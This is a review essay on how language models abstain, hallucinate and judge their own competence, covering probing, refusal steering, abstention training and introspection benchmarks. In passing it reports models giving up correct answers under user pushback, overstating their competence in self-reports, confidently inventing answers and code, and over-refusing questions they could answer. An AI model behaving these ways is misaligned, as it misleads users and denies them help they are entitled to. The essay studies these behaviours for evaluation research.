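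The gap looks even wider in an informal experiment posted on a forum. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with a balanced accuracy of 97.4%, while the model declined only 24.4% of the unanswerable ones. It also declined 27% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions didn't indicate which questions had answers. But the unanswerable questions included matters of opinion and speculation, while the answerable ones came from trivia collections. A probe can separate those by style, and a model that gives an opinion when asked for one isn't hallucinating.

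These experiments test whether a model acts on a signal, but that signal may describe only the question and not the model's own knowledge. Any careful reader can see that a problem divides by zero or that a passage omits a date. A model could spot every contradictory licence plate and still invent the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that avoiding wrong answers and declining unanswerable questions require different signals.

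### Refusals that depend on the date

Researchers often study missing knowledge by comparing easy questions with questions about events after a model's training data end. The model gets most of the first kind right and most of the second kind wrong, so a probe that only detects mentions of recent years can seem to predict errors. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei built a set of 784 questions, ConfabQA, to separate errors from recent dates. It has 143 questions about well-known facts, 488 about events after the cutoff, and 153 about obscure facts from before it. One of the obscure questions asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in the training data, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.

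Qwen answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of those from after the cutoff. It refused 147 questions, all from after the cutoff, which was only 37% of the questions in that group that it couldn't answer. It got 156 of the earlier questions wrong and refused none of them. Nearly every question from after the cutoff names a year, and nearly every refusal opens with a remark about the model's knowledge cutoff. Qwen's "I don't know" therefore seems to depend on the date in the question, not on whether it can recall the fact.

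The two other models had almost the same overall accuracy, 30 to 32%, but quite different refusal rates. Llama 3.2 3B refused 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer, and Gemma 2 2B's rate was between those of the other two models. Since the three models were about equally accurate, most of this difference must come from training.

Kazei then trained probes to predict, before a model produced its first token, whether it would refuse or give a wrong answer. He compared each probe with the best of four classifiers that used the words or simple features of the question instead of hidden states. The probe's accuracy was 7.4 points higher than the best classifier's for Qwen and 16.3 points higher for Gemma. For Llama, the margin was 2.2 points, within the variation between test splits. On Qwen's post-cutoff questions alone, the margin was 9.6 points, so the probe was detecting more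 than a recent date.

A signal of this kind has to exist, because the model computes its first word from the same hidden state. When Kazei converted the Qwen probe's direction into a score for each token, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of "as", the first word of most refusals, so the probe detects that a refusal is about to begin. Qwen's hidden states were much less informative about whether an answer would be right.

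He also steered Qwen along this direction, using 30 answers of each original type. The steering strength is relative to the length of the hidden state.

| Original answer | Push | Begins like a refusal | Complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.9 towards refusing | 97% | 30% refusals |
| Right | 0.9 towards refusing | 63% | 57% still right |
| Refusal | 1.2 away from refusing | 0% | 77% wrong, 17% refusals |
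| Right | 1.2 away from refusing | 0% | 93% still right |

Almost all the wrong answers now began like refusals, but fewer than a third actually declined to answer. The rest mentioned a date and then gave an answer anyway. Kazei got about the same share of refusals by making the model start with the opening words of a refusal, without changing its hidden states, so the direction seems to control the first word and little else. Pushing the other way turned most refusals into wrong answers. Qwen did not have the correct answers to the questions it had refused, so removing the refusals only exposed the user to more errors.

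Gemma was easier to steer. A very strong push turned 87% of its wrong answers into complete refusals. Pushes shorter than the hidden state converted 30 to 40%, while pushes of the same length in random directions converted 3 to 20%. Qwen graded the answers in all these tests, including its own. Regrading the steered answers with another model gave similar rates.

The models also differed in how well their hidden states predicted right answers. On PopQA, the probe outperformed features of the question by 25 points for Llama 3.2 3B, 4 for Qwen3-1.7B and 6 for the larger Qwen3-4B. Llama's developers had trained their models to refuse questions that the models tended to answer confidently and wrongly, while the published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such stage. Perhaps this training strengthened the internal signal as well as changing what the model says. But the families differ in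 many other ways, and nobody has compared Llama models trained with and without this stage.

### Teaching a model to abstain

In the usual form of abstention training, developers ask the model many questions with known answers and mark its replies. They label a question "known" if the reply was right and "unknown" if it was wrong. The training target is the correct answer for known questions and "I don't know" for unknown ones. Developers then train the model further (fine-tune it) to produce these targets.

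Grading a single reply is a poor way to test whether a model knows the answer. A lucky guess counts as known, and a question the model usually gets right can count as unknown because of one slip or an oddly formatted answer. The model is then trained to answer one question and decline another, even though its hidden states for the two are nearly the same. It may end up declining both kinds of question, including ones it could answer before.

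In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) use a probe to clean the labels, a method they call GeoDe, for geometric denoising. They mark the model's answers to 10,000 trivia questions and train a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. For each question in a second set, they compute how far its hidden state lies from the probe's boundary. They fine-tune the model on only the 25% of questions farthest from the boundary, because the labels are least reliable near it. The training target is the correct answer if the hidden state is on the side of right answers, and "I don't know" otherwise.

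An and colleagues use two F1 scores to measure both kinds of mistake. Suppose a model originally knew the answers to 50 of 100 questions. After training, it answers 35 of those correctly and declines 15. Of the other 50, it declines 40 and gets 10 wrong. Its answering score combines a recall of 35/50 with a precision of 35/45, which gives 0.74. Its abstention score combines a recall of 40/50 with a precision of 40/55, which gives 0.76. Declining questions it originally knew lowers both scores.

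The table gives the answering score and then the abstention score for Llama 3 8B. All the training questions were trivia.

| Method | Trivia | Search questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that invites abstention | 0.79 / 0.35 | 0.61 / 0.56 | 0.83 / 0.06 |
| Training on marked replies | 0.77 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.78 | 0.70 / 0.58 |
| GeoDe | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.78 | 0.82 / 0.59 |

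Ordinary abstention training raised the abstention score on every question set but considerably reduced helpfulness on the two sets not used in training. GeoDe recovered most of the loss on science questions and half of it on search questions. GeoDe's benefit was smaller with Qwen3-8B, and its answering score on science questions was lower than with ordinary training (0.82 against 0.87).

The cleaned labels can only be as accurate as the probe. When a familiar subject leads a model to a wrong answer by association, the hidden state tends to look like correct recall. In Cheang and colleagues' tests, training LLaMA to refuse such errors had little effect. GeoDe would probably label many of those questions "known" and train the model to answer them.

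An abstention also doesn't guarantee that the rest of a reply is true. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies in which models had declined to explain an invented concept. In 17% of them, the model then stated something false about a related concept or described another concept that doesn't exist.

### Scores of current models

Unlike most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, the test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) scores a wrong answer lower than an abstention. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It reports two numbers besides accuracy:

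score = % right − % wrong

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

When the test appeared in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best score, 4.8, and only two other models scored above zero. By September 2026 the leading models scored above 40. The table uses figures from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a report by Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test. The share of wrong answers can be calculated from the two columns before it.

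| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, share of all questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 15% | 7.5% | 42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 51% | 19% | 43 |

The two models' scores are almost equal, but they behave very differently. Astra answers more questions correctly, but it guesses on about half of those it can't answer correctly, while Argon usually declines. Which is better depends on how harmful errors are. The test subtracts one point for each wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues derive a penalty of three points for a confidence threshold of 0.75. With that penalty, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6, if neither changed its answers.

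A developer can evidently change this behaviour a lot. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91% for an earlier and smaller Google model, which made up an answer to nearly every question it couldn't answer. Argon's accuracy was 5 points lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's, so some of the improvement may have come from declining questions it could have answered.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions from *AA-Omniscience* that had become too easy or were public, and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, v1.1, so its results aren't comparable with the old ones. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its score implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly, or roughly 69% of those it doesn't get right.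 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11%, which implies that it answers about 59% correctly and about 5% wrongly. Even among the strongest models, higher accuracy doesn't go together with declining to answer instead of answering wrongly.

A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question. On an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that is unlikely to have had the best sense of its limits. The test is whether a model abstains more often when it should than when it shouldn't.

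*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tests this with multiple-choice questions on Arctic science that include an option to abstain. Each question has two versions, one with the correct answer and one with a wrong answer in its place. When the correct answer was present, eight recent models abstained at rates from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra, with the Claude models between 36 and 49%. Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the change was statistically clear in just two models. General caution therefore explains far more of the variation in abstention than whether a correct answer is available. The test can't show why, because a model that doesn't know the fact has good reason to abstain on both versions.

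More reasoning doesn't reliably help models abstain. According to Xiros and colleagues, AbstentionBench, a 2025 collection of unanswerable questions, showed that training models to reason made them abstain less. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested models on 6,069 instructions for robots, each paired with an image, and found that models in the GPT-5.4 family abstained less as their reasoning effort increased. Across the six main models, the abstention rate was 41% when the object named in the instruction was missing from the scene, and under 3% when the instruction could refer to more than one object.

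Larger models do better on some kinds of impossible programming requests but not on others. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) gave such requests to 17 open models, which refused 31% of them and answered 54% with code that had no real basis. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 solvable requests, so they had room to be more cautious. Larger models were better at recognising tasks that theory rules out, but a model with 671 billion parameters still wrote code for every non-existent JavaScript or Rust package it was asked about. Rewording a request changed the rate of baseless code by up to 21 percentage points.

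In engineering too, whether a model rejects an impossible task can depend on the form of the request. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026) asked models to design beams for loads 10 to 30% beyond the point of collapse. Three models returned full designs with the status "solved", although they could calculate the limit precisely in a separate question. Many of these replies stated that the load exceeded the limit. When asked only whether a design was feasible, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible new design, including ones they had accepted in full answers, and did not reject any feasible ones. Telling models when to decline increased rejections of the original beams but did not work consistently on new designs.

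## Asking a model about its own competence

The simplest method is to ask the model. A user can type "How reliable are you on contract law?" without access to hidden states or a set of marked answers. But a model can give a true reply without drawing on anything about itself. News reports about chatbots that invent court cases are common, so a model may call itself unreliable on case law because that is what people write about chatbots, and in that case it would give the same reply even if it were excellent at law.

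### What would make the reply introspective

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose that a process counts as introspection only if it gives information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Under a looser definition, an accurate report counts if the internal state caused it. They compare this to a case in which an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature, and the person wakes up, reads the thermometer and correctly reports a fever. The fever caused the report, but the experimenter could have read the thermometer just as well.

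This gives two requirements for a model's reply about its own competence. The reply must depend on the model's own state, so that it would change if the model's ability changed but the question did not. It must also be more accurate than a reply another model could give from the same evidence. This second requirement applies the comparison between self-probes and cross-model probes to verbal replies. Together, the requirements are hard to meet. A probe also assesses the model from outside and adds almost no computation, and in Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' tests it usually predicted success better than the model's stated confidence, though the probe had been trained on marked answers.

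Song and colleagues applied their definition to temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At 0 the model always writes its most likely token, and at 2, their maximum, it often writes unlikely ones. They asked two GPT models and two Gemini models to write a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judge from the sentence whether their temperature was high or low. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence and others for a "crazy" one. All four models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting.

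In a second experiment, each model also judged sentences written by the other three. Models were no more accurate about their own temperature than about another model's, and they did no better than guessing in either case.

This result provides little evidence about competence, because temperature acts after the network has computed its probabilities. No hidden state directly contains the setting, and the model could at best detect that it had written words to which it had assigned low probability. But whether a model can recall a fact does affect its hidden states, so a report about recall can be based on them.

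### A yes-or-no test of the knowledge boundary

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AwarenessBench*, ask models directly whether they can answer a question. They use 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond and 255 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a harder collection. The model first answers a question. In a separate conversation, it sees the same question again and replies only "Yes" or "No" to whether it knows how to solve it. The separation keeps the first answer from influencing the second. The score is

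score = (right answers with "Yes" + wrong answers with "No") / all questions

The benchmark combines this test with three others into a self-awareness score out of 100. The other three check whether the model understands that it has no body, whether it recognises its own writing, and whether it names the same favourites (such as an ice cream flavour) each time. The table gives the combined score for ten of the 18 models.

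| Model | Self-awareness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without thinking | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with thinking | 56.3 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 56.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 48.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.7 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 32.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 28.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 23.6 |

A model can raise this average by always choosing vanilla, so the ranking is a poor guide to how well each model can detect its limits. The ranking is also unstable. On the smaller set of questions that the researchers chose for comparison with people, the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking fell from 65.9 to 49.3.

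Li, Xu and colleagues give a random baseline of 20.2 for the knowledge-boundary test, but by their formula random guessing should score 50. If a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly and says "Yes" at random half the time, it scores *a*/2 + (1 − *a*)/2, which is one half for any *a*. A model could therefore score above the published baseline and still do worse than random guessing.

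A model can also score well just by recognising which questions are harder. A model that answers 150 of the GPQA questions and 25 of the HLE questions correctly would score 61 by saying "No" to everything. It would score 84 by saying "Yes" to every GPQA question and "No" to every HLE question, which only requires recognising which collection is harder. To detect self-knowledge, the test would need a second model's predictions of the first model's success for comparison.

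The comparison with people is also less informative than it looks. The weakest of three human groups scored 50.6% above the median model on self-awareness. But people answered only 15 of the knowledge-boundary questions, and the researchers gave every participant a perfect 100 for recognising their own writing because three people in a pilot made no mistakes.

### Predicting behaviour from a model's description of itself

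*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) includes the missing comparison with other models. It studies behaviour in general, and only one of its nine evaluations, Capability, is about getting answers right. The others cover topics such as demographic bias, lying under pressure, reward hacking and misuse of tools. The pool has twelve entries from six labs: six small and medium-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each entered both with and without reasoning.

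Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a particular behavior under different conditions. In the sycophancy test, for example, the conditions are exam subjects, and the behavior is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. The model predicts its rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates. It scores well on the sycophancy test if it predicts higher rates for the subjects where it abandons correct answers more often.

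The table gives the average correlation over all nine evaluations and the correlation for Capability alone.

| Source of the prediction | All evaluations | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model, shown the questions but asked about "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 | 0.40 |
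| Other models, shown the questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Other models' answers about themselves predict a model's behaviour better than its own answers do (0.35 against 0.24). Part of this advantage probably arises because the 0.35 uses the mean of many models' answers, which partly cancels individual errors. Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers separately with every model's behaviour. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with that of other models. On this fairer comparison, a model's description of itself is about as accurate for other models as for itself.

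A model can beat outsiders only where its behaviour differs from theirs. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of it does with

model-specific share = 1 − (*r* / *c*)²

where *r* is the correlation between the model's rates and other models' average rates, and *c* is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If *r* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.9, the share is 0.21. For Capability the share is only about 0.04, because models largely find the same subjects hard. The test therefore reveals little about whether models can introspect on their competence, since there was hardly anything private to report. It is more informative about practical value. From a description alone, models could barely rank subjects by how well they would do, while anyone with other models' exam results could rank them very well.

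In some of the other evaluations, nearly all the variation is specific to the model, and self-reports also did badly there. Giving the model a record of its own past behaviour raised the average correlation to 0.19, but a separate model with the same record reached 0.28. Like Xiao and colleagues' work on correctness, this suggests that having a record of a model's results is more useful for predicting it than being that model.

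Asking a model about itself consistently made its answers more flattering. Models predicted higher Capability scores for themselves than for AI agents in general, and lower rates of harmful behaviour, by 15 percentage points when they had only a description. The frontier models showed no clear improvement over the smaller ones. On four evaluations suitable for the comparison, the correlation when the models could see the test questions was 0.36 for the frontier models and 0.32 for the others, and the frontier models did equally well when asked about AI agents in general.

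### Training on another model's behaviour

Models may have private information but need training to report it. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how changing the prompt would affect their behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B explained a short program containing a function randomNum(max, min). It claimed in 26 of 30 attempts that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it actually returns 2 to 11. After the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30 attempts, so the original names had evidently misled the model.

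An automated system found thousands of such behaviours and tested edits to the prompts. Each test became a yes-or-no question, such as whether renaming the parameters would change the answer. The label was "Yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points and "No" if it changed it by at most 15. Training on these questions improved predictions considerably, including on kinds of prompts not covered in training.

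Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B improved as much when trained on another model's behaviour as when trained on their own. If training had taught the models to use information about their own internal states, training on their own behaviour should have worked better. They seem to have learned how prompts affect language models in general. Factual and programming errors are only some of the behaviours whose causes the experiment covers.

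Fine-tuning might also hide private information instead of revealing it. Xiao and colleagues therefore repeated their comparison on five models without fine-tuning them, and again found no consistent advantage for self-prediction.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports the opposite result for explanations. In its test, a predictor uses a model's explanation of one answer to predict how the model will behave on related questions. The researchers replaced that explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. Predictions were better with the model's own explanation in every family tested, and the researchers take this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. But a model that tends to weigh cost heavily will probably also mention cost in its explanations. Its explanations would then reveal its habits, which could account for the better predictions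 even if the model has no access to the process behind the particular answer. The test also doesn't measure whether the answers were right.

### Detecting an injected concept

The clearest evidence that models can report an internal state comes from experiments that create the state artificially. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers add a direction that represents a concept, such as bread, to a model's hidden states. They tell the model that they may have done this and ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. In control trials, they use the same prompt but add nothing. Because the prompts are identical, a model that can tell the two kinds of trial apart must be using its internal state.

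Gemma 3 27B could detect some concepts injected into its activations. The injections were fairly strong and made at layer 37 of 62, and the model never reported detecting one in control trials. The researchers split 500 concepts by how often the model detected them. It detected the 242 easier ones in 66% of trials and the 258 harder ones in 9%.

Naming the injected concept is less impressive than detecting the injection, because adding a "bread" direction makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. To detect the injection, the model has to respond to something being unusual. The researchers traced this detection to two groups of features. One group produces "No" by default, and the other responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the first. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that respond to known names suppress the model's default of declining to answer in much the same way.

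The ability to detect an injection appears during training on preferences. Before any chat training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. In tests of successive versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability was still absent after the model was trained to imitate good replies, and appeared after it was trained on pairs of better and worse replies. Shuffling which reply in each pair was labeled as better almost eliminated the ability.

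Chat training also seems to suppress these reports. With a weaker injection, Gemma detected 11% of injected concepts. After the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusals, it detected 64%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7%. Models may therefore be able to report more about their internal states than they normally do.

None of this shows that a model can report its own competence. An injection is a disturbance that never occurs in ordinary use, whereas failing to recall a birthday is ordinary and need not cause unusual activity inside the model. The direction that separates easily detected concepts from the others makes words like "facts" and "knowledge" more likely and words like "confused" and "ambiguous" less likely, so it may be related to confidence. But the experiment did not test whether the model uses this direction to judge its own answers.

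### Accurate reports that appear late in training

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) study a state that training produces, which is closer to competence than an injected concept is. They require a self-report to be faithful, meaning it matches what the model does, and grounded, meaning the process it describes causes the report.

Researchers trained Qwen3 models to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters with random preferences. Gregor Samsa, for instance, might be choosing a washing machine, with noise and price each rated from 0 to 1 and weighted −0.8 and −0.4. A machine with a noise of 0.2 and a price of 0.9 scores −0.52 for him and beats one with a noise of 0.7 and a price of 0.1, which scores −0.60. In the experiment, each character had five weights. The training data contained the choices but not the weights. In a separate conversation,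 the researchers asked the model to give the weights as numbers, then compared them with the weights its choices implied.

| Stage of training, 32B model | Correlation of choices with the true weights | Correlation of reported weights with the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could describe how it was choosing. Accurate reports then appeared quite suddenly, although nobody had trained it to give them. The weights behind its choices were random, so it could not have guessed them from common sense or knowledge of other AI systems. Model size also mattered, since with the standard training, the Qwen3 models below 32B learned to choose well but not to report their weights accurately.

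Atkinson and colleagues think the delay came from where the model stored the preferences. As training continued, the model stored them five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough to be used by the mechanisms it already had for putting information into words. When they trained only the first 10 to 20 of a 14B model's 40 layers, which forced the information into early layers, the model's reports became much more accurate.

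They also found signs of grounding. For 32 pairs of models, they estimated how much each trained part contributed to making choices and to reporting weights. The two patterns of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. All the accurate models were built from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so some of the difference may come from the extra training itself.

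This is good evidence that a model can describe something it has learned, but competence may be harder to describe than a preference. The model has to use Samsa's weights every time it chooses a washing machine, so they have to affect its hidden states. But it can answer a question about contracts without using its success rate in contract law. Blandfort and Pawar similarly think that no single run of a model represents its behaviour across many situations. If they are right, a model is more likely to have usable information about whether it can answer a particular question than about how reliable it is in a whole field.

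### The value of "I am unsure about this field"

How much a model's doubt should change a user's mind depends on how much more often the model expresses doubt about fields where it is unreliable than about fields where it is reliable. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is unreliable in some field. If the model expresses doubt about 40% of the fields where it is unreliable and 20% of those where it is reliable, an expression of doubt should raise the user's estimate to 46%, while its absence should lower the estimate only to 24%. These rates are invented, but the weak correlations in Blandfort and Pawar's tests suggest that models' actual self-assessments also provide only modest evidence. Because models tend to overstate their competence, their assurances of competence deserve particular caution.

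A model's doubt about its competence in a field is also mostly evidence about language models in general. Asking another model about the field would probably be about as informative, and two models may agree only because they were trained on the same text about AI's weaknesses. That text may be out of date, since it describes the models that existed when people wrote it. A new model may therefore express doubt about mathematics because its predecessors were bad at it.

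When a model says it is unsure, the reason can also be unclear. Ren, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested 18 frontier models on more than 3,500 questions and found that the models struggle to tell whether their uncertainty comes from an ambiguous question or from their own limitations. A user told only "I am unsure" can't tell whether to reword the question, look the answer up or consult an expert.

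If other models have been tested in a field, their results are much better evidence of a model's competence there than its own opinion. In philosophy or long-range strategy, there may be no such results, and the model's stated doubt may be the only evidence the user has. Asking whether the model has doubts takes little effort, and any doubt it states is a reasonable basis for checking the answer. But the answer may still need checking if the model states no doubt.
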